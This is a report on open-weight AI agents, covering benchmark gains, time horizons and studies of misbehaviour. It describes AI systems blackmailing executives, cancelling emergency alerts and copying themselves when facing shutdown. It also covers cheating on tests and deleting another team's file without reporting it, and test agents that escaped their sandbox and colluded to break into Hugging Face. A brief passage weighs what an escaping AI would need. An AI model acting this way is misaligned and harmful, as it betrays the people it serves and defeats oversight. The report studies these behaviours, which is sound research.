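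OpenAI released a closed model trained to reason in this way, o1-preview, in September 2024, but kept the details of its training secret. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published the weights and the method, so any company with enough hardware and skill could copy the approach. DeepSeek reported that a version trained without worked examples of reasoning had improved from 15.6% to 71% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and had learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its own steps. *How far behind are open models?* puts the delay between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months on one benchmark.

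The same method can train agents. In each attempt, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses what to do next. After perhaps fifty such steps, a program checks the result. If the result is correct, training reinforces the whole series of steps, including those in which the model recovered from a mistake.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that this works less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Choosing a good research direction is an example. Reconciling accounts is much easier to check, because the totals either match or don't. But a program that checks only the totals would also reward an agent that had broken into a bank to get the statements.

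### The main releases

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was still mainly an assistant. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates from four benchmarks that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, until then. Llama could use software tools, and Meta reported a score of 88.5% on a test of picking the right function and giving it the right inputs, though most of the tasks took a single step.

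R1 reasoned much better but was still a weak agent. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. In that test, however, a fixed program decided the order of the steps. According to SemiAnalysis, people used R1 for little real work.

By the summer of 2025, developers were training open models specifically to act as agents. In July the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba released Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August. The developers reported that their models fixed 62% to 70% of the SWE-bench faults.

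Z.AI released GLM-5 early in 2026, and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* describes the model as focused on agents that plan, write and debug software by themselves. By February, the best open model on SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5, was less than one percentage point behind the closed Claude Opus 4.5, according to *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier* (2026). So many models scored around 80% that the test could no longer separate the best ones, and developers increasingly reported results on harder tests.

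| Model | Release | Agentic score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 88.5% on choosing and filling in a function, mostly in one step |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with a fixed order of steps |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 69.6% on SWE-bench Verified |
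| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 58.6% on the harder SWE-bench Pro |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0; 58% on AutomationBench |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026; weights promised for 4 November | 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0; 73% on AutomationBench |

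Most of these scores come from the developers, who used different scaffolds, so a difference of a few points means little. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the last two models.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights before the end of the month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The model can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which helps an agent keep track of a long task. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand was so great that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within three days.

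K3 did much worse on some agentic tests than its general reputation suggested. It completed only 13% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which agents carry out through a computer's command line. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it completed 67%, slightly more than the closed Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AutomationBench, which covers work in business software and is probably the closest of these tests to the accounting agent's job, K3.1 Pro scored 73%, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 5.5.

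The jump from 13% to 67% matters for decisions about release. Someone who tested K3 in July would have found a poor command-line agent, but within about three months Moonshot had turned the same underlying model into a very good one. Few people who download the weights have Moonshot's skills or hardware, but a large company or a government might. Part of the jump may have come from fixing one weakness, since the model's AutomationBench score, which started at 58%, rose by less.

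K3.1 Pro is still uneven. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38.1 on a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific computing, while Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 and GPT-6 Astra 68.1.

Open models can also do long, skilled work outside benchmarks. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test with Firefox. The browser's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, so a skilled reader can work out where the flaw is. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, a task that would have needed a human specialist a few years earlier.

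Most users rent computing power or pay a company to host these models, which are hard to run at home. Understanding AI describes an attempt to run a compressed version of Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model about a third the size of K3, on a personal computer. It produced half a token per second. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards take a year or less to match the best AI models. If this continues, a good home computer should be able to run a model about as capable as K3 by the middle of 2027.

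### Time horizons

METR developed a measure called the time horizon to show how long a task an agent can handle, which benchmark scores do not show. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR sets tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most of them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to do the same work and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

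chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Those numbers are close to METR's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This put it roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released nine months earlier. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, already had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR also found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. It added no more open-weight models to its public list between November 2025 and May 2026.

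Closed models have since gone much further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks, and finds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about every 4.3 months.

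A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in METR's tests knew no more about a project than a new contractor would, so someone familiar with it might need much less time.

The figures are rough. METR (2026) warned that an estimate could easily be twice or half the true value, partly because the older set had only about 230 tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that many of the human times for the newer tasks are themselves estimates. A large ratio between the time horizons of two early models may also reflect only a small difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as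 those taking 30. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The most serious doubt is whether the results carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague and no program checks the answer. METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and the researchers judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on this work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests would have been 33 and 41 times as long.

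Naam's comparison is a good reason not to let an agent do a week of someone's job unsupervised. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because some of the skills an escaping AI would need have results that are easy to check. It could easily tell whether a stolen password worked or a copied program ran on a new server. It would need much more judgement to keep itself running for months while people tried to stop it.

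### How far open models are behind

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from about two months to ten. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. Its later analysis found an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compared the difference in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimated lag is longer in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate was six to seven months.

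The choice of test explains some of this variation. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score. This is less likely with private questions, so the private figure is probably a better guide to how far open models lag on unfamiliar tasks.

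Estimates also depend on the choice of closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares the best open model with a closed model that has the same score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. That gap measures how long open developers took to reach GPT-5.4's level, not how long they will need to reach the best closed model available on the same day, which may be well ahead. If closed models are pulling away, reaching that model's level will take longer than 3.4 months.

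The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it shrinks when a strong open model comes out and then grows until the next one. Testing more closed models than open ones can also exaggerate the lag, because a closed model is then more likely to reach a given score early by chance.

The lag and METR's doubling time give a rough idea of how long a task open models could handle by late 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is *L* months behind has a horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times shorter. With a starting horizon of 27 hours, a four-month lag gives about 12 hours, seven months gives about 7 hours and ten months gives about 4 hours. Kimi K2 Thinking was about nine months behind on METR's tests, so the lower figures may be more realistic. Even 4 hours would be several times Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon.

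These estimates mostly support Alexander's guess that open models are about six months behind, though they do not show that the gap will last. Control researchers told Dickson that trouble would appear in the laboratories first. By these estimates, if a closed model did something alarming on the day of its release, governments would have perhaps four to ten months before an equally capable open model appeared, and longer if the laboratory had noticed and reported the problem during testing.

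### Long tasks and the tool view

Open-weight models, like closed ones, can now act for long periods. NTIA's reason for postponing the subject was sound in 2024, but it does not apply to a model that can spend hours finding a way into a browser. Supporters of open release can no longer argue that the models only answer questions.

Longer time horizons are compatible with the view that AI systems are tools and with LeCun's picture of them as research assistants. An agent that works through a firm's accounts all afternoon, does exactly what the owner asked and stops when it has finished is a very good tool. Time horizons measure what a system can do, whereas the two sides disagree about what it tends to do.

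Longer tasks make rare bad habits matter more. If a model works around a restriction without permission once in every thousand actions, the chance that it does so at least once is about 0.5% in a conversation with five actions and about 39% in a task with 500. A rate that would be tolerable in an assistant could therefore be unacceptable in an agent, and researchers can find out the real rate only by watching what agents do when something gets in their way.

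## What controlled tests of open-weight agents found

To measure how often agents misbehave, researchers give them a task in a simulated office or on a sealed-off computer, repeat it many times and count the runs in which an agent does something harmful that nobody requested. An agent that does harm when told to has shown that it can, but not that it tends to do so unasked.

### Self-replication at Fudan University

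*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each model a scaffold that let it run commands on a computer and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

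OpenAI and Google had given their closed models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. Pan and colleagues thought the companies had been too optimistic. But the Fudan task was easier in one respect, because the agent started on a machine that already held its weights and code.

Neither model refused, so their developers had apparently not trained them to decline such requests. That is worrying if a criminal tells them to copy themselves, but it does not show that either model would do so unprompted. Pan and colleagues also described a system that copied itself to avoid being shut down, but the researchers, playing a bad actor, had added code that told it to do so. In one failed trial, the agent suspected that its own model server was causing a conflict and shut it down, which ended the run. This was probably a mistake, but it does not look like the behavior of a system with a strong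 survival instinct.

The same group extended the experiment to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Eleven of the models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. A Mistral model and Qwen2.5 32B each succeeded in 70% of trials, and Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%. This time the agents had to copy themselves to a separate virtual machine, but the instructions included the passkey. They did not have to pay for a server, and nobody was trying to stop them.

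Another scenario came closer to testing propensity. An agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without an explicit instruction. Pan and colleagues describe survival in these runs as a precondition for the agent's long-term goal, so survival was a means to an end, as it was for Russell's coffee robot. The runs show that such copying can happen, but they don't establish that it is common.

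These results are out of date as measures of ability. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

The Fudan researchers used open-weight models because an agent running on a closed model cannot make an independent copy of itself, since the copy would still need the company's servers.

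Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested self-replication along with other dangers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted open and closed models into green, yellow and red zones for each danger. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow. This conclusion is less alarming than Fudan's, partly because the laboratory judged how serious the risk was, while Pan and colleagues treated a successful copy as crossing the line.

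### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study that tested whether models would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Its researchers gave each of 16 models a business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it with another AI system and that he is having an affair. It can then threaten to reveal the affair.

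Most of the models chose blackmail, and whether a model had open weights made no obvious difference. VentureBeat reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, chose blackmail in 79% of runs. The closed models GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed the executive in only 12% of runs, according to iAfrica, but in a modified version of the scenario. OpenAI's closed o3 and o4-mini also had adjusted tests, with rates of 9% and 1%. The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

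In another scenario, a model could leak confidential documents to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, a model controlled a company's emergency alerts while an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. LawAI reports that the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average, and that DeepSeek-R1 did so most often, at 94%.

Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. Fortune (2025) wrote that Anthropic had set up the experiments to leave the models few options. Within a few emails, a model encountered a threat to its existence, a secret it could use and discouragement from talking to its colleagues. Real offices seldom combine all three, so the 79% figure is not a forecast of how often DeepSeek-R1 would blackmail an employer. But the setting was meant as a stress test, and failures in it can still be informative. For the emergency scenario,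 Willison quotes the researchers as excluding any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when the scenario gave it no reason to let the executive die. The remaining models were therefore responding to a motive rather than cancelling alerts at random.

A better objection is that the motive came from the prompt. In the reasoning that Willison quotes, GPT-4.5 justified cancelling the alert as a way to keep AI policy focused on America, an aim the researchers had supplied. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and it is poor evidence that AI systems have aims of their own. But users routinely give agents goals. The owner of the small firm asked her agent to reconcile her accounts, and that goal was enough to lead it to break into the bank.

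The models may also have been playing a role. The emails resembled the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on fiction can predict how such a story usually continues. Role-play would make little difference to an executive who received a real threat, but it matters for predicting when models will resort to blackmail. If a model does so only when its situation resembles a thriller, it poses less risk in ordinary uses such as bookkeeping.

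Anthropic's researchers examined whether the models treated the scenario as real. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model that recognizes a test may therefore look safer than it is. The researchers did not experimentally change whether the model treated the scenario as real, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

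### Newer models in the same scenarios

Other researchers have repeated the scenarios on models released since then. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used two of the scenarios to test a method of prompting models to reason about ethics. Every model clearly refused to leak documents, with or without the method, and the blackmail runs mostly ended in refusals or hedging. The method had little misconduct to prevent, so the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

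In August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, an independent auditor tested the model on three of the scenarios (Agarwal 2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*). The auditor ran each scenario 100 times in the main test and compared K3 with three other models. K3 never leaked documents or let the executive die, but it sometimes chose blackmail.

| Model | Weights | Test | Blackmail rate |
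|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Anthropic, 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | Anthropic, 2025, modified scenario | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | Anthropic, 2025 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | Anthropic, 2025 | 96% |
| Kimi K3, on Moonshot's service | Open | Agarwal, 2026 | 4% |
| Kimi K3, hosted elsewhere | Open | Agarwal, 2026 | 22–26% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | Agarwal, 2026 | 98% |
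| GPT-4o | Closed | Agarwal, 2026 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | Agarwal, 2026 | 0% |

Agarwal works for a small organisation, and he gave the models a single prompt and no tools, so his figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Even so, his own results vary strikingly between models. Claude Opus 4 nearly always chose blackmail and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, so training can evidently remove this behaviour, at least in a well-known scenario. But newer models are not automatically better, as DeepSeek V4-Pro's results show.

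The two results for K3 come from the same weights. On Moonshot's service, the model reasoned before it answered and a filter screened the traffic, while the other company ran it with reasoning off and no such filter. Agarwal changed both at once, so his results cannot show which mattered. They do support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends partly on the system around a model. They also show that a good result from a developer's own service may not hold for people who download the weights.

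K3's outputs usually identified the scenario as a test. In the runs without reasoning, they did so in 91% of the blackmail scenarios and 98% of the lethal ones. Agarwal checked a sample of 100 runs by hand and found the name of Anthropic's set of tests in 42 and a mention of Anthropic itself in 53. K3's training data evidently included information about the experiment, so its good behaviour in the lethal scenario is weak evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar one.

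Yet K3 sometimes chose blackmail even after saying that the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in at least 22 of the 100 runs and failed to mention a test in only 9, so it must have done both in at least 13. A critic could reasonably call those threats role-play, because threatening a fictional executive harms nobody. That defence is harder to make for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which mentioned a test in only 1% of runs.

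A model that makes no blackmail threats in 100 runs may still make them occasionally. A model that chose blackmail 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no threats in 100 runs. Millions of people use some of these models, so a rate too low for such a test to detect could still cause many incidents.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Tests of cheating avoid some of these problems because they don't need a scenario with a villain, an affair or a threat to replace the agent. Researchers give an agent normal work and see whether it takes a shortcut that passes the automatic check without doing the job. They call this reward hacking. One example is the coding agent that rewrites a failing test.

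In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that includes such tests. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

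The four open-weight models in the comparison cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, lists open models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot among the worst performers. The best closed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%. But the two models that cheated most, Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%), were also closed.

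The open models therefore did badly overall, but closed weights do not make an agent honest. Recent training may matter more. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, and only slightly less often than the best open model. Developers of open models may make similar progress, though people can keep running the older versions for years.

The figures are rough, since the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan classifies reward hacking as loss of control, but deleting a colleague's file is small-scale misalignment, since people can still stop the agent.

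*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether clearer instructions would stop agents from cheating. Each of 22 frontier models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with ordinary instructions and 8.5% of the time with the strictest ones, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

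This result partly supports LeCun's comparison of safeguards with a car's brakes. The instruction prevented about three-quarters of the cheating, which is a worthwhile reduction, but brakes that failed one time in four would be unsafe.

The UK AI Security Institute found less cheating in its own cybersecurity tests of closed models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, over 475 runs each. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

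Agents that keep notes and tools from one task to the next can go wrong in additional ways. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examined agents that expand their own memory and set of tools. The agents kept cheating and reusing unsafe tools, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents accumulate these notes and tools through their scaffold, so a test of a newly installed agent could miss the problem.

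Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. Vaid assigned the conditions, so these results show cause and effect. They count against Zuckerberg's hope that large numbers of agents will keep one another in check, although the agents he has in mind would have competing owners, while Vaid's were working together.

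In August 2026 the security company Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's K3 had escaped from a test environment built by the UK AI Security Institute. American models had recently done the same and then attacked other organisations, but K3 did not attack any, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs, and the escape is at least as clear a sign of skill as of an inclination to escape. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, described the danger in terms of misuse, complaining that K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model".

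### What downloadable weights add to the research

Many of these experiments were easier, or only possible, because the weights were public. Pan and colleagues could not have watched a closed model make an independent copy of itself. Agarwal could test K3 without Moonshot's filter and found a blackmail rate about six times as high as with it. He also published the records of his runs so others could check them.

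Researchers can also study an open model's internals. In *TrustMI* (2026), they strengthened or weakened the internal representation of trust in versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo. At one setting, the success rate of attacks on Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 33.6% to 7.1%. The researchers also ran Anthropic's blackmail and leaking scenarios on these models. Work like this could eventually help answer the objection that models can detect tests, because a researcher might be able to alter a model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

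Closed providers can also cut off an outside tester. Agarwal's audit used OpenAI's models for comparison and as judges, and some of his questions dealt with dangerous biology. OpenAI revoked his access for prohibited biological use. Its caution was understandable, but nobody could have revoked the access of a researcher running downloaded weights.

This is a strong argument for openness, although anyone could already download K3 when Agarwal published his results. Developers could get much of the benefit by giving outside researchers full access to the weights for a few weeks before deciding whether to release them.

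### Where the results leave the two views

These tests most weaken the tool view's premise that serious harm has to come from a person who wants it. Agents deleted other people's files, cheated after being clearly forbidden to, and threatened an executive, though no user had asked for any of it. LeCun's claim that we set machines' goals is only partly right, because the researchers set the goals but the agents chose means that nobody had approved. Andreessen's stronger claim, that AI does not want anything, is harder to test, because an agent that blackmails somebody to finish an assigned task may have no wants beyond the task.

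Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the tool view fits these results better, because they already accepted that models sometimes deceive people and expected engineers to reduce the problem. The falling rates at Anthropic and OpenAI match that expectation, but DeepSeek V4-Pro shows that not every developer has done this engineering.

The agent view also fits some of the results poorly. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the most capable models were the most honest, though they should behave worst if resistance to control came naturally with intelligence. Self-replication has become much easier for models, yet the UK institute had not seen one attempt it spontaneously. K3's blackmail rate changed several-fold with its settings, which does not look like the steady pursuit of an aim.

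People who hold the agent view can reply that a clever system with bad aims would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and that most models increasingly suspect tests. They may be right, but then good results could never count against their view, and Andreessen's old complaint that they offer no testable hypothesis would have some merit. They would do better to say in advance what result would reassure them. A reasonable candidate would be a low rate of misconduct in private, realistic scenarios by models whose internal workings showed no sign that they had recognised a test.

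The open-weight agents in Gray Swan's comparison cheated far more often than the best closed ones, and their developers cannot correct copies that have already been downloaded. This gives the safety camp an argument against release that does not depend on criminal misuse. Supporters of openness have a good answer, because two closed models did worse than all four open ones. A rule based on measured behaviour would stop some models of both kinds, but one based on whether the weights are public would have allowed the two worst models.

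## What incidents with deployed agents show

The victims in the blackmail tests were fictional, but in 2026 agents attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. In the largest known case, agents running on closed models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had spent a weekend inside part of the company's infrastructure. The system had reached some internal datasets and passwords, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the system's actions but did not know whose model was responsible. It reported the break-in to the police.

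Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own agents had done it. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

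The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But some that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in a system meant for installing software, then used previously unknown flaws in that system to reach the internet. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

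The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances the company had to notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
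| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI closes some gaps and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
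| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI therefore found out nine days after the break-in began. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had at first thought that they wanted the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

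Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, and their written reasoning often acknowledged it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its height quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A few agents therefore did try to keep others in check, as Zuckerberg hopes agents will, but far more encouraged one another.

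Some of this behaviour closely fits the instrumental convergence thesis. Agents with different tasks all collected passwords, access and information, because these would help the group with almost anything. But the agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, and some crashed or ended their runs to gather information for the others. LeCun could fairly point out that none of this required a wish to dominate, but the agents still caused a serious break-in.

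OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had rewarded some of these attempts. The company thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training agents to work in teams.

### Misaligned agents or a badly supervised test

The break-in can also be read as a failure of containment. OpenAI gave powerful hacking agents impossible tasks and a lot of computing time, left its best monitoring off and ignored early warnings. It later found that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a new test based on ExploitGym, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding systems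 more than a hundredfold.

That strongly supports the view that the danger lies in the system around a model, though OpenAI blames misalignment as well as missing safeguards. Both explanations can be right, since the agents misbehaved and the test was not supervised well enough to catch them. The hundredfold improvement is less reassuring for open weights, because it depends on instructions and software that a person who downloads a model can leave out. Even with these measures, if they cut the rate of attacks from one in 50 runs to one in 5,000, a million runs would still produce about 200 attacks.

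OpenAI regained control once it knew what was happening, so the incident was not a full loss of control. It stopped the tests on 20 July and had locked away the research model's weights by the end of the month. Before OpenAI found out, hundreds of agents had acted for days against the wishes of everyone concerned, and nobody was trying to stop them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that present models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

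### What the break-in means for open weights

Supporters of open release could point out that keeping the weights closed had not protected anyone. The industry letter published three days after OpenAI's admission argued that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing. In this case, insiders had not noticed either. Control researchers had correctly told Dickson to expect trouble in the leading laboratories first.

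Because the weights were closed, OpenAI could shut down the agents, withdraw the model from its own researchers and search a large record of the agents' reasoning to find out what had gone wrong. It could have done none of this with copies that other people had downloaded. The incident is reasonably good evidence that a developer who still controls a model can limit the damage, though it does little to show that closed models are safe.

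Hugging Face's defence gave supporters of openness a better argument. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruder's 17,000 recorded actions with leading closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and filters cannot distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety requires broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere".

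In its own disclosure, his company drew a narrower lesson. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Providers can also approve trusted defenders in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack. But advance approval does not help a company that never expected to need it, and it does not keep stolen passwords and attack data on the company's own systems, which was the other benefit Hugging Face mentioned.

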